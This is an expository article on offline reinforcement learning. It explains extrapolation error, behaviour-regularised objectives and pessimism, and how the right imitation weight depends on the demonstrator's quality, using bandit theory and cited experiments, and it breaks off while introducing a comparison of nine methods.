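# How strongly to imitate offline data when the demonstrator's quality is unknown

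## The dataset, the demonstrator and the pull toward imitation

Many systems learn to act from records of someone else's behaviour. A robot may learn from logs of people steering it by remote control, or a treatment policy from hospital records. The learner cannot try actions out while it trains, so it must settle how closely to copy the records. Close copying keeps it to behaviour the records cover but also reproduces their mistakes. The choice is hardest when nobody knows how good the recorded behaviour was.

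For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), six people remotely operated a simulated robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod, recording 50 demonstrations each. Two operators were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026), Guo, Ren and colleagues trained policies to imitate either the better pair or the worse pair, with 100 demonstrations from each pair. Given 25 seconds, policies trained on the better pair succeeded in 55% of attempts and those trained on the worse pair in 35%. Given 100 seconds, the rates were 57% and 52%. Most of the gap on this task came from slowness that the policies had learned from their demonstrators. On another task, moving a can between bins, extra time closed much less of the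 gap. A demonstrator's quality therefore depends on how it is measured, since one operator can be nearly as good as another at finishing the job but far worse at finishing it quickly.

Without the labels, an engineer with all 300 recordings would not know which fumbles to keep. If the arm copied everything, it would learn the average behavior of the six people. To depart from the recordings, the engineer would have to trust an estimate of how well other movements would have worked.

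### Terms

At each step the arm is in a *state* $s$ (the positions of the gripper and the nut), takes an *action* $a$ (a small movement) and receives a *reward* $r$, a number that scores the step. Mandlekar and colleagues used the simplest kind of reward, which records only whether the arm completed the task. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

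$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *demonstrator*, or behaviour policy, is the person, program or mixture of them that chose the recorded actions, and is usually written $\beta$. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) defines it as the distribution of actions observed in the dataset for each state. By that definition, every dataset has a single demonstrator, even if several people produced the data, though it may be a blend that matches none of them.

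*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning on the recorded pairs of states and actions. It makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the new policy and ignores the rewards. *Offline reinforcement learning* also learns only from previously collected data, but it aims for the highest return (the standard account is Levine, Kumar and colleagues' *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). It can in principle improve on the demonstrator, for example by joining the good first half of one recording to the good second half of another. To do so it needs a *critic*, or Q-function, whose value $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

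### How extrapolation error arises

The dataset consists of single steps $(s, a, r, s')$, where $s'$ is the state that came next. For each of them the learner moves $Q(s,a)$ toward a target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

The record supplies $r$ and $s'$. The action $a'$ comes from the policy under training, and the dataset may hold nothing like it.

For example, suppose the arm earns 1 for placing the nut and 0 otherwise, so no true value exceeds 1. Just above the rod, every operator lowered the nut slowly, which has a true value of 0.8. Nobody ever dropped it from a height, but the critic is a neural network and still assigns dropping a value, say 1.5. A policy that favours high values then shifts toward dropping. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the preceding action becomes $0.99 \times 1.5 = 1.485$, when it should be about 0.79. The operators did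 record that preceding action, so the error now affects value estimates in a part of the task that the data covers well. If updates keep passing the inflated value back, the estimate ten steps before the drop is still 1.36.

A robot that could practise would drop the nut or miss the rod and learn that the estimate was wrong, but a robot learning offline never tries the action, so the error remains. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this *extrapolation error* and traced it to three related causes. The dataset may contain nothing close to the action in question. It may contain too few samples of the environment's random outcomes. And training weights the critic's errors by how often the dataset contains an action, rather than by how often the new policy will take it.

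Nothing in this requires the critic to err upward on average. The policy's search for high values picks out the upward errors. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, made the asymmetry exact. Let $f(x)$ be the true worth of an option, $\hat f(x)$ its estimated worth, $x^*$ the best option and $\hat x$ the option with the highest estimate. Then

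$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_x\big[f(x^*) - \hat f(x)\big] \;+\; \sup_x\big[\hat f(x) - f(x)\big].$$

The first term is small if at least one good option has a fair estimate. The second is the largest overestimate among all the options, so one badly overrated movement among thousands of untried ones can make it large.

The circular target is only part of the explanation. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari games from the same stream of experience, with only one agent in each pair choosing the actions. The passive agent generally failed to learn, although the same data sufficed for the active one. The researchers then computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's critic, so that the targets no longer depended on the passive agent's own estimates. The inflated values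 disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. This suggests that the circular target amplifies an error that originates in the network's extrapolation to actions that rarely appear in the data.

More data of the same kind may not help either. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of a simulated running robot. The algorithm's returns were negative while its critic predicted enormous ones, and a larger dataset did not close the gap.

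### The regularised objective

The common remedy is to let the policy seek high values while charging it for moving away from the demonstrator. In the general form that Wu and colleagues set out, the learner solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\, Q(s,a) \;-\; \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $D$ is a divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) and $\alpha \ge 0$ is the *imitation weight*. A larger weight means closer copying. Notation varies, and some papers attach the coefficient to the critic's term instead, so that a larger number there means weaker copying.

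At $\alpha = 0$ the imitation term vanishes and the policy maximises the critic's estimate, including its errors. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the objective approaches behaviour cloning. *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (2024) rescales this weight to run from 0, pure optimisation against the critic, to 1, pure cloning.

What happens in between is easiest to see when $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also use. The best policy then has a closed form:

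$$\pi(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \beta(a\mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

The policy starts from the demonstrator's action frequencies and raises or lowers each one according to the action's estimated value. Suppose the demonstrator took action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and the critic scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.8. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy chooses B 13% of the time, hardly more than the demonstrator did. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it chooses B 69% of the time, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ it chooses B practically always.

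Whether 69% is an improvement depends on the actions' true values, which the formula does not contain. If the critic is right about both actions, the policy's expected value is 0.71, against 0.53 for the demonstrator. If B is really worth 0.2, the policy gets 0.29 and the demonstrator 0.47. The data, the critic and the weight are the same in both cases, which is why it is hard to set a universal default for the weight. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025), which presents one recent algorithm of this family, calls the cloning coefficient its most important setting and advises tuning it for each environment based on how suboptimal the dataset is.

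### Optimality bias

Not every method has an explicit $\alpha$, so comparing methods calls for a broader notion. Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed *optimality inductive bias*, or optimality bias for short: the degree to which a method updates its policy on the belief that the demonstrator was optimal. They rank the main families loosely, as

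$$B_{\text{MAX}} \ge B_{\text{EXPL}} \ge B_{\text{IMPL}} \ge 0.$$

Cloning imitates the data most strongly, because it treats every recorded action as the right one. Methods with an explicit constraint, such as the penalty above, come second, and methods with an implicit constraint come third. Implicit methods still fit recorded actions, but give more weight to those that the critic scores highly.

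The ranking is loose because a method's position can change with its coefficient. An explicit penalty with a tiny weight may constrain the policy less than an implicit constraint with a large one. A later measurement is at least consistent with the ranking. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) defined a reference region meant to contain 95% of a clone's actions and counted how often three policies with the same starting point left it. The clone left it 6.8% of the time, a policy with an explicit cloning term 16.8%, and a policy trained on critic-weighted recorded actions 31.3%. The actions outside the region tended to have high critic values, as extrapolation error would predict.

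Optimality bias describes the method, not the data. Cloning has the maximum bias whether the recordings come from an expert or from random actions. Blondé and colleagues did not give their algorithms any information about dataset quality, and their results across the range of qualities depended on whether the built-in assumption about the data was correct.

The scale also doesn't distinguish between two reasons a learner may stay close to the demonstrator. The learner may treat the demonstrator as skilled, or it may lack a reliable estimate of what other actions would lead to. Its behaviour can look the same in both cases.

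### Two reasons to stay near the data

There are two separate reasons to imitate the data. The demonstrator may be skilled, and the critic's value estimates may be unreliable. Discussions of the imitation weight often conflate these reasons, but two experiments separate them by each removing one of the two uncertainties.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested a case in which the demonstrator was known to be good. They recorded a million steps from a trained expert controlling a simulated one-legged hopper, then trained a new agent on the recordings using a standard algorithm with no pull toward imitation. The agent soon began to take actions that the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. The data showed expert behavior, but the critic's estimates for other actions were unreliable, and some were higher than its estimates for the expert's actions.

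*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests imitation in a toy problem where the critic is exactly right everywhere. An action is a point in the plane, and the best action is $[0,0]$, but the recorded actions cluster around $[2,2]$. All the standard cloning penalties tested left the policy between the two points. For a squared-distance penalty with weight $\alpha$, each coordinate of the policy's action works out to $2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 1 for $\alpha = 1$ and about 0.18 for $\alpha = 0.1$. The policy reaches the best action only at $\alpha = 0$, so with a perfect critic and a poor demonstrator, any imitation makes it worse.

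Real datasets are seldom at either extreme. Kumar and colleagues built a small grid world that has both problems. The goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the demonstrator walks to the bottom right, with some random moves along the way. Unrestricted learning spread large errors from rarely visited squares into well-visited ones. Restricting learning to the demonstrator's own policy kept errors down but strongly biased the result toward the wrong route. A looser restriction did best because it confined the errors and still left room to turn toward the goal. Staying somewhat close to the data therefore helped even though the demonstrator was designed to be bad at the task.

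Their bound on the final loss has the same two parts. For a set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner may consider, and in lightly simplified notation,

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\, C(\Pi)\,\delta \;+\; \tfrac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, b(\Pi)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the critic's error on a single update, $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the data, and $b(\Pi)$ measures how much performance is lost by excluding the best policy. Widening the set of permitted policies raises $C$ and lowers $b$. A poor demonstrator makes $b$ large under a tight restriction, but does not reduce the critic's error outside the data.

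If the reason for caution is the critic's uncertainty, distance from the demonstrator is only a proxy for it. Buckman and colleagues compare penalties on distance with penalties on uncertainty, which mark an action down more when the data contain less information about it. As the dataset grows without limit, the uncertainty penalty shrinks to zero. The distance penalty remains, and their analysis doesn't guarantee that it will ever let the learner reach the best policy. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator that acted almost at random. Matching its action frequencies means acting almost at random too, even when the recordings contain enough information to learn a strong policy.

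Skill and coverage can conflict. When Ostrovski and colleagues made the active agent take more random actions, it played worse, but the passive agent came substantially closer to matching its performance. A skilled demonstrator who never tries other actions gives the learner excellent actions to copy but very little evidence about anything else.

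## Why the best strength depends on how good the demonstrator was

A skilled demonstrator and an informative one call for different amounts of copying. The difference is easiest to work out in a *bandit* problem, which has no sequence of steps. The learner uses a record of earlier choices and their rewards to pick one option, called an *arm*, and stays with it. No value estimate feeds into another, so errors cannot build up as they do in a critic. The learner only has to decide how to weigh the demonstrator's habits against the recorded rewards. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, solved much of this problem and then extended the analysis to sequences.

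### The coverage coefficient

They describe a dataset by one number. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the optimal policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the dataset that consists of that state and action. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

$C^* = 1$ means the data came from an optimal demonstrator. Gaps in the data raise $C^*$ only at states and actions the optimal policy would visit. In a bandit, the optimal policy always plays the best arm $a^*$, so $C^* = 1/\mu(a^*)$, where $\mu(a^*)$ is the probability that the demonstrator picks that arm. $C^*$ is 1.25 for a demonstrator who picks the best arm 80% of the time, 10 for one who picks uniformly at random among ten arms, and infinite for one who never picks the best arm.

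Nobody can compute the coefficient $C^*$ from the data alone, because that requires knowing which arm is best. It also doesn't depend on how bad the other arms are. A demonstrator who always plays an arm worth 0.01 less than the best one has an infinite $C^*$, even though copying that demonstrator would lose only 0.01 in reward per play.

### Three rules for choosing an arm

Suppose the record holds $N$ picks. Arm $a$ appears $N(a)$ times with an average payoff of $\hat r(a)$, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The *best-average* rule takes the arm with the highest $\hat r(a)$, however few records stand behind it. The *most-played* rule takes the arm with the highest $N(a)$ and ignores the payoffs. This is imitation with the demonstrator's lapses filtered out, since the learner copies only the commonest choice. The *lower-bound* rule is pessimism, and takes the arm with the highest value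 of

$$\hat r(a) - \sqrt{L/N(a)},$$

where $L \ge 0$ sets the size of the penalty. The usual choice is $L = \tfrac12\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)$, with $|\mathcal A|$ the number of arms and $\delta$ a small accepted chance that some arm's true average lies further from its recorded average than the penalty allows.

The best-average rule fails when many arms have few records. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a case in which the demonstrator plays the best arm 91% of the time and otherwise picks among $N^3$ other arms, where $N$ is the number of records. Each of these other arms gives a reward slightly higher than the best arm's half the time and nothing otherwise. With 500 records, about 45 go to the other arms, nearly always to 45 different ones. One rewarded record is enough to give an arm the highest average, and the chance that none of the 45 was rewarded is about one in 35 trillion.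 The rule therefore almost always chooses an arm with one good record over the best arm, which has about 455. Collecting more data does not help, because the number of arms grows with $N$. The rule would recover if the number of arms were small and fixed, but robot control is closer to the extreme case, since hardly any exact movement appears in the data twice.

The most-played rule can err only if the best arm fills no more than half of the record. When $C^*$ is below 2, the demonstrator picks the best arm more than half the time, and the chance of such a record falls exponentially:

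$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-N\Big[\log\tfrac{C^*}{2} + \tfrac12\log\tfrac{1}{C^*-1}\Big]\Big).$$

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $1/C^*$. For the demonstrator who is right 80% of the time, it is 0.223, so with 50 records the expected loss is at most $\exp(-50\times 0.223)$, or about 0.000014. For a demonstrator who is right 55% of the time, the bracket is 0.005 and the bound at 50 records is 0.78, which guarantees very little. Bringing that bound below 0.0001 takes about 2,000 records.

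If the demonstrator plays the best arm 40% of the time and another arm 60%, $C^*$ is 2.5 and the rule picks the wrong arm. More records only make this error more certain. If the demonstrator instead plays the best arm 40% of the time and three others 20% each, $C^*$ is the same, but the rule still picks the best arm. So when $C^*$ is above 2, we can't tell from the coefficient alone whether the rule will fail.

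The guarantee for the lower-bound rule takes one line. Write $b(a)$ for the penalty $\sqrt{L/N(a)}$, $r(a)$ for an arm's true average and $\hat a$ for the chosen arm, and suppose that every true average lies within $b(a)$ of the recorded one. Then

$$r(a^*) \le \big[\hat r(a^*) - b(a^*)\big] + 2b(a^*) \le \big[\hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a)\big] + 2b(a^*) \le r(\hat a) + 2b(a^*).$$

The middle step holds because the rule chose $\hat a$, the arm with the highest lower bound. Only the best arm's penalty remains in the final bound, so arms with few records increase the loss by at most a logarithmic factor. Since the best arm has roughly $N/C^*$ records, the loss is of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. The same steps work with any other arm in place of $a^*$, so the rule does nearly as well as any arm the demonstrator recorded often, even if the best arm is missing from the data.

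With two arms and 50 records from the demonstrator who is right 80% of the time, this bound limits the lower-bound rule's loss to 0.73, while the limit for the most-played rule is 0.000014. Real losses are usually smaller than these limits, but the limits shrink at very different rates as data grows. Four times as much data roughly halves the lower-bound rule's limit and reduces the most-played rule's limit to its fourth power.

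The change at $C^* = 2$ occurs because, below that value, the counts are evidence of which arm is best. For $C^*$ of 2 or more, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a loss smaller than order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. Their proof compares two worlds with the same demonstrator, in which the less-played arm is slightly better in one and slightly worse in the other. The counts look alike in both worlds, so only the noisy payoffs can distinguish them. When $C^*$ is below 2, this construction is impossible because the demonstrator must play the best arm more than half the time. Without this or a similar guarantee about the demonstrator, the counts show only how precisely each arm's payoff has been measured.

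### The penalty as an imitation weight

The best-average and most-played rules are the two extremes of the lower-bound rule. At $L = 0$ there is no penalty, so the rule picks the arm with the highest average. When $L$ is very large, the averages hardly matter, and the rule picks the arm with the smallest penalty, which is the one with the most records. The weight $L$ therefore controls how strongly the rule imitates the demonstrator.

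Suppose that in a record of 50 picks, arm A appears 40 times with an average of 0.5 and arm B appears 10 times with an average of 0.7. The learner picks B if $L$ is below 1.6 and A if it is above. With $\delta = 1/N$, the setting that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, $L$ is 2.65, so the learner picks A, the demonstrator's favourite. If the record were ten times as long, with the same proportions and averages, the crossover would rise to $L = 16$, but $\delta = 1/N$ would give an $L$ of only 3.8, so the learner would switch to B.

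$L$ therefore has less influence as evidence accumulates, like the uncertainty penalties that Buckman and colleagues analysed and unlike a distance penalty with a fixed $\alpha$.

### No single weight is best for both kinds of data

Two small datasets show why the weight is hard to set without knowing the demonstrator. Each has 50 records of two arms whose true averages are 0.5 and 0.4. In one, a fairly good demonstrator played the better arm 33 times ($C^*$ about 1.5). That arm always pays 0.5, while the worse arm pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. In the other, a poor demonstrator played the better arm only 8 times ($C^*$ about 6). Here the better arm pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the worse arm always pays 0.4. The chance of ending up with the worse arm is then:

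| Demonstrator | Best average ($L=0$) | Lower bound ($L=2.65$) | Most played ($L$ very large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better arm played 33 times of 50 | 20% | 3% | 0% |
| Better arm played 8 times of 50 | 36% | 86% | 100% |

Raising the weight helps with the good demonstrator and hurts with the poor one. But with 5,000 records in the same proportions, the lower-bound rule's error with the poor demonstrator falls below 0.1%, while the most-played rule still fails every time.

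These datasets follow the two constructions with which Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no setting of $L$ is best throughout. Up to constant factors, they showed that there is a bandit with $C^* = 1.5$ and another with $C^* = 6$ on which the rule's expected loss is at least

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{\sqrt L}{N},\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big)\,e^{-32L} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\!\Big(1,\sqrt{\tfrac{L}{N}}\Big)$$

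respectively. To match the exponential rate of the most-played rule at $C^* = 1.5$, the factor $e^{-32L}$ must itself shrink at that kind of speed, so $L$ has to grow like a power of $N$. At $C^* = 6$ that growth makes the loss fall more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$, the best achievable rate. If $L$ grows only like the logarithm of $N$, the rule is nearly optimal at $C^* = 6$ but loses the exponential rate at 1.5.

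The theorem concerns rates. With the usual setting and 50 records, the minimum loss it establishes for $C^* = 1.5$ is below $10^{-35}$, which is too small to matter in practice. The table is better evidence that the choice makes a practical difference. The lower-bound and most-played rules differ by 3 percentage points with the good demonstrator and 14 with the poor one, and the best-average rule is worse than both with one demonstrator and better than both with the other.

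### When the right choice varies with the situation

Most decisions depend on circumstances. In a *contextual bandit* the learner first sees one of $S$ contexts, such as a patient's diagnosis, and then picks an action, which has no effect on the context that comes next. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that with two or more contexts the lower-bound rule has an expected loss of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

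and that no rule can guarantee better than this for any value of $C^*$, apart from logarithmic factors. The rule needs no knowledge of $C^*$. With 10 contexts and 10,000 records, the expression is 0.001 for an optimal demonstrator, 0.004 at $C^* = 1.01$ and 0.033 at $C^* = 2$, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the demonstrator gets worse.

The rule adapts because it compares actions separately in each context. Where the demonstrator took the best action at least ten times as often as all the others combined, that action's penalty is so much smaller that the rule almost always copies it. In the remaining contexts, the data are mixed and the rule has to rely on the payoffs, so its error shrinks at the slower rate of $1/\sqrt N$. These contexts are rare when $C^*$ is close to 1, because their combined frequency is at most of order $C^* - 1$, which is why that factor appears in the formula.

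Pessimism comes closer to the best achievable rate here than in the single-context bandit, partly because that rate is now slower. No rule can achieve the exponential rate that pessimism missed before. Suppose one context turns up once in $N$ cases on average. It has about a 37% chance of never appearing among $N$ records, and a learner that has never seen it can only guess. Under any rule, each such context adds about $1/N$ to the expected loss.

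When there is more than one context, copying the most-played action can fail even if $C^*$ is below 2. In a version of their example with $C^*$ at 1.25, one context makes up a quarter of the cases the learner will face, and only one action there earns a reward. The demonstrator chose that action very slightly less often than a useless one. In the other context no action earns a reward, so no choice is a mistake. Overall, the demonstrator acted optimally in 80% of the records, the same share as in the plain bandit, where the imitator's expected loss was at most 0.000014. Here the imitator keeps picking the useless action and loses 0.25 per case on average, because the demonstrator's mistakes are all in one context. An overall score for the demonstrator is therefore a poor basis for setting a single imitation weight for all contexts.

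The theorem's penalty is $\sqrt{2000\log(2S|\mathcal A|/\delta)/N(s,a)}$, where the plain bandit has ½ in place of 2,000. Rashidinejad and colleagues needed the large constant for their proof. At ordinary sample sizes, a penalty this large would make the rule behave much like pure imitation, so the constant still needs tuning even though the formula adapts.

### What is proved for sequences of decisions

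For full sequential problems, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty of the same kind at every update of the critic. Leaving out logarithms, and writing $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective length of the task, they proved that the loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}}$$

for every $C^*$, and of order $S/((1-\gamma)^4N)$ when $C^*$ is within roughly $1/N$ of 1. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee less than order

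$$\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N} + \sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}}.$$

Apart from the powers of $1-\gamma$, the upper and lower limits agree when the data are almost perfectly expert and when $C^*$ is clearly above 1, say 1.1 or more. They disagree in between, when the demonstrator is very good but occasionally slips, because the upper limit contains $C^*$ and the lower limit contains $C^* - 1$. At $C^* = 1.01$ and with plenty of data, they differ by a factor of ten in loss, or a hundred in the number of records needed.

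Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured that pessimism is optimal in this range too, and that the gap is a weakness of their proof. In a contextual bandit, a much smaller penalty is enough to rank the best action first. In a sequence of decisions, each action's score also includes an estimate of what follows, and differences in those estimates can outweigh differences in the penalties. Whether they do depends on the *value gap*, which is how much better the best action is than the alternative. They closed the gap in their proof for one three-step example by treating large and small value gaps separately.

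Later work has tightened other parts of the picture. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) improved the loss for tasks of fixed length $H$ from order $\sqrt{H^5SC^*/n}$ to $\sqrt{H^3SC^*/n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, and so matched the lower limit's dependence on $H$. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that pessimistic value iteration reaches an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ with about

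$$\frac{S C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

records. They also sharpened the result with a clipped version of $C^*$, which asks for less data on the states that the optimal policy visits most, and proved a matching lower limit in terms of that version. Their guarantee holds for every level of accuracy, whereas earlier algorithms needed a very large dataset before they became optimal. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) brings the value gap into the analysis directly, with upper and lower limits that agree up to factors of the task's length and logarithms.

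None of these results settles the conjecture. Li and colleagues proved a rate that scales with $C^*$ or its clipped version, so it lacks the speedup that a factor of $C^* - 1$ would give for nearly expert data. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) describes optimality over the whole range as proved for sequential problems, but the 2021 paper proves it only at the two ends.

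### When nothing is known about the demonstrator

All of these guarantees start from a limit on $C^*$, which is an assumption about the demonstrator. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dropped it. They fixed the number of records $n_i$ for each arm and let any arm be the best. Their rules choose the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

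where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's recorded average and $\alpha$ here can take either sign. A negative $\alpha$ gives pessimism, zero gives the best-average rule (which they call greedy) and a positive $\alpha$ gives optimism, which favours the arms with the fewest records. In the terms used here, optimism is a negative imitation weight.

They proved that every rule in this family, within a range of $\alpha$ symmetric around zero, has the same worst-case loss up to logarithmic factors. This loss is of order $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$, so the arm with the fewest records determines it. No rule can do better in the worst case, so all of these rules are *minimax optimal*.

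Rashidinejad and colleagues, by contrast, found that pessimism beats the best-average rule by a wide margin. Sentenac and colleagues point out that the two analyses take the worst case over different sets of problems, since one fixes $C^*$ and the other does not. Pessimism can exploit a guarantee that the best arm has a good share of the records, but if the best arm may have only one record, no rule can find it reliably and pessimism has no advantage. A worst-case argument for staying near the data therefore depends on believing that the demonstrator played good arms reasonably often.

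Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule comes close to the best possible result on every individual problem. For example, arm 1 might be better in one two-armed problem and arm 2 better in its mirror image. A rule that leans toward arm 1 does very well on the first problem, a rule that leans toward arm 2 does very well on the second, and both are minimax optimal. Any single rule must do much worse than the specialist on at least one of the two problems, and the ratio of its loss to the specialist's grows without limit as data accumulate. Both losses shrink exponentially, so this result, like the theorem on $L$, is more about how fast losses shrink than how large they are, but it does rule out a proof that one fixed leaning is best on every problem.

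Their case for pessimism is that it needs less from the data. The lower-bound rule does well if at least one good arm has many records. The optimistic rule needs a good arm such that every worse arm has many records, because any neglected bad arm might attract it. The greedy rule needs both conditions together. Suppose the demonstrator recorded a random $m$ of $k$ arms very thoroughly and each of the others once. The guarantee for pessimism is then better than the guarantee for optimism with probability at least

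$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

Suppose the demonstrator has no skill, so the well-recorded arms are a random selection. The chance that at least one of them is in the better half of all the arms is only 50% for two arms with one well recorded, but 83% for four arms with two well recorded and 99.6% for ten with five. With many arms, even a random selection usually includes a decent one, and a pessimistic method will choose it.

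The formula compares guarantees, so Xiao and colleagues checked actual losses in simulations. With two arms, pessimism and optimism each did best on half of the problems. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which pessimism did best approached 100%. With 100 arms, pessimism did best when the demonstrator had concentrated on either the best arm or the tenth best. Optimism did best when the demonstrator had rarely tried the good arms and played the rest evenly.

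Xiao and colleagues give a further justification for pessimism that weights each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best arm's value, even for someone who knew which arm it was. By that standard, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. The standard favours pessimism partly by design, since a learner's losses count for less when the best arm has few records. They present it as a description of when pessimism works well, which is when the data contain good information about the best arm.

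Sentenac and colleagues add a reason based on comparison with the demonstrator rather than with the best arm. In many applications the demonstrator is the system already in use, and the first requirement for a replacement is that it be no worse. Methods based on relative pessimism make this comparison their training objective. Let $m_i$ be the number of records for arm $i$ and $m$ the total. For a single decision, leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case shortfall against the demonstrator is $\sqrt{1/\min_i m_i}$ for optimism and at most $\sum_i\sqrt{m_i}/m$ for pessimism. Pessimism therefore becomes safer as the data become more lopsided. With two arms recorded 25 times each, both expressions equal 0.2. With 49 records of one arm and 1 of the other, the expression is 1 for optimism and 0.16 for pessimism.

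The preference can reverse when success is defined differently. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) holds the dataset fixed and treats the true payoffs as uncertain, starting from a prior belief about them. It then minimises *regret*, the shortfall from the best arm, at a chosen level of confidence. Suppose one arm is certain to yield 0 and several others have an expected payoff of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A learner that penalises uncertainty by slightly more than two standard deviations chooses the certain arm and gives up 0.2 on average. Avoiding the uncertain arms raises regret because they could turn out well as well as badly. In simulations the greedy rule clearly beat a published lower-bound algorithm, and Petrik and colleagues found no penalty size that made the algorithm better than greedy.

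However, their greedy rule differs from the one that failed earlier. It picks the arm with the highest expected payoff after combining the records with the prior, and a suitable prior already discounts lucky results. Suppose an arm has only one record, a success, and the prior is equivalent to one earlier success and three failures. The arm's recorded average is 1, but its expected payoff is only 0.4, so the rule would instead pick a well-tested arm that pays 0.5. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the learner has a trustworthy prior. The rest is about aims, since Petrik and colleagues accept that penalizing uncertainty is right for someone who wants the highest payoff that can be guaranteed at a given confidence level.

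Pessimism does worst when the data come almost entirely from bad arms. Suppose there are ten arms, and the demonstrator tried the five worst many times and the five best hardly at all. The lower-bound rule picks a bad arm, because the good ones have too little data to get a high lower bound. The optimistic rule picks a good arm, because all the neglected arms are good. If the demonstrator had chosen five arms at random, the chance of choosing the five worst would be 1 in 252, which is the exception in the formula that compares the two guarantees. The chance could be much higher for a demonstrator with a systematic fault, such as the one in Kumar and colleagues' grid world who kept walking to the wrong corner. Even then, the pessimistic learner does about as well as the demonstrator, while an optimistic learner may do far worse if it is wrong about the neglected arms.

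## What experiments show from random data to expert data

The bandit proofs rely on counting how often each action appears in the data. Such counts aren't useful for a neural network that controls a robot, so the evidence there comes from training the same methods on datasets of different quality. Blondé and colleagues did this with nine methods.

### Nine methods on graded data

The data came from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, and covered three simulated running robots: the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Each robot has five datasets. The *random* data comes from an untrained policy, the *medium* data from a partly trained agent, and the *expert* data from a fully trained agent. *Medium-replay* contains all the data collected while training an agent to medium level, and *medium-expert* combines the medium and expert data.

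Two of the nine methods, SAC and D4PG, are for robots that can practise, and do nothing to keep the policy close to the data. Behaviour cloning, at the other extreme, only imitates the data. BRAC, from Wu and colleagues, and BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, limit the policy's distance from the demonstrator, while CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers the critic's values for actions outside the data. BCQ, from Fujimoto and colleagues, draws candidate actions from a clone of the demonstrator and adjusts them only slightly. The implicit methods, AWR and CRR (advantage-weighted and critic-regularised regression), weight recorded actions by their estimated value.

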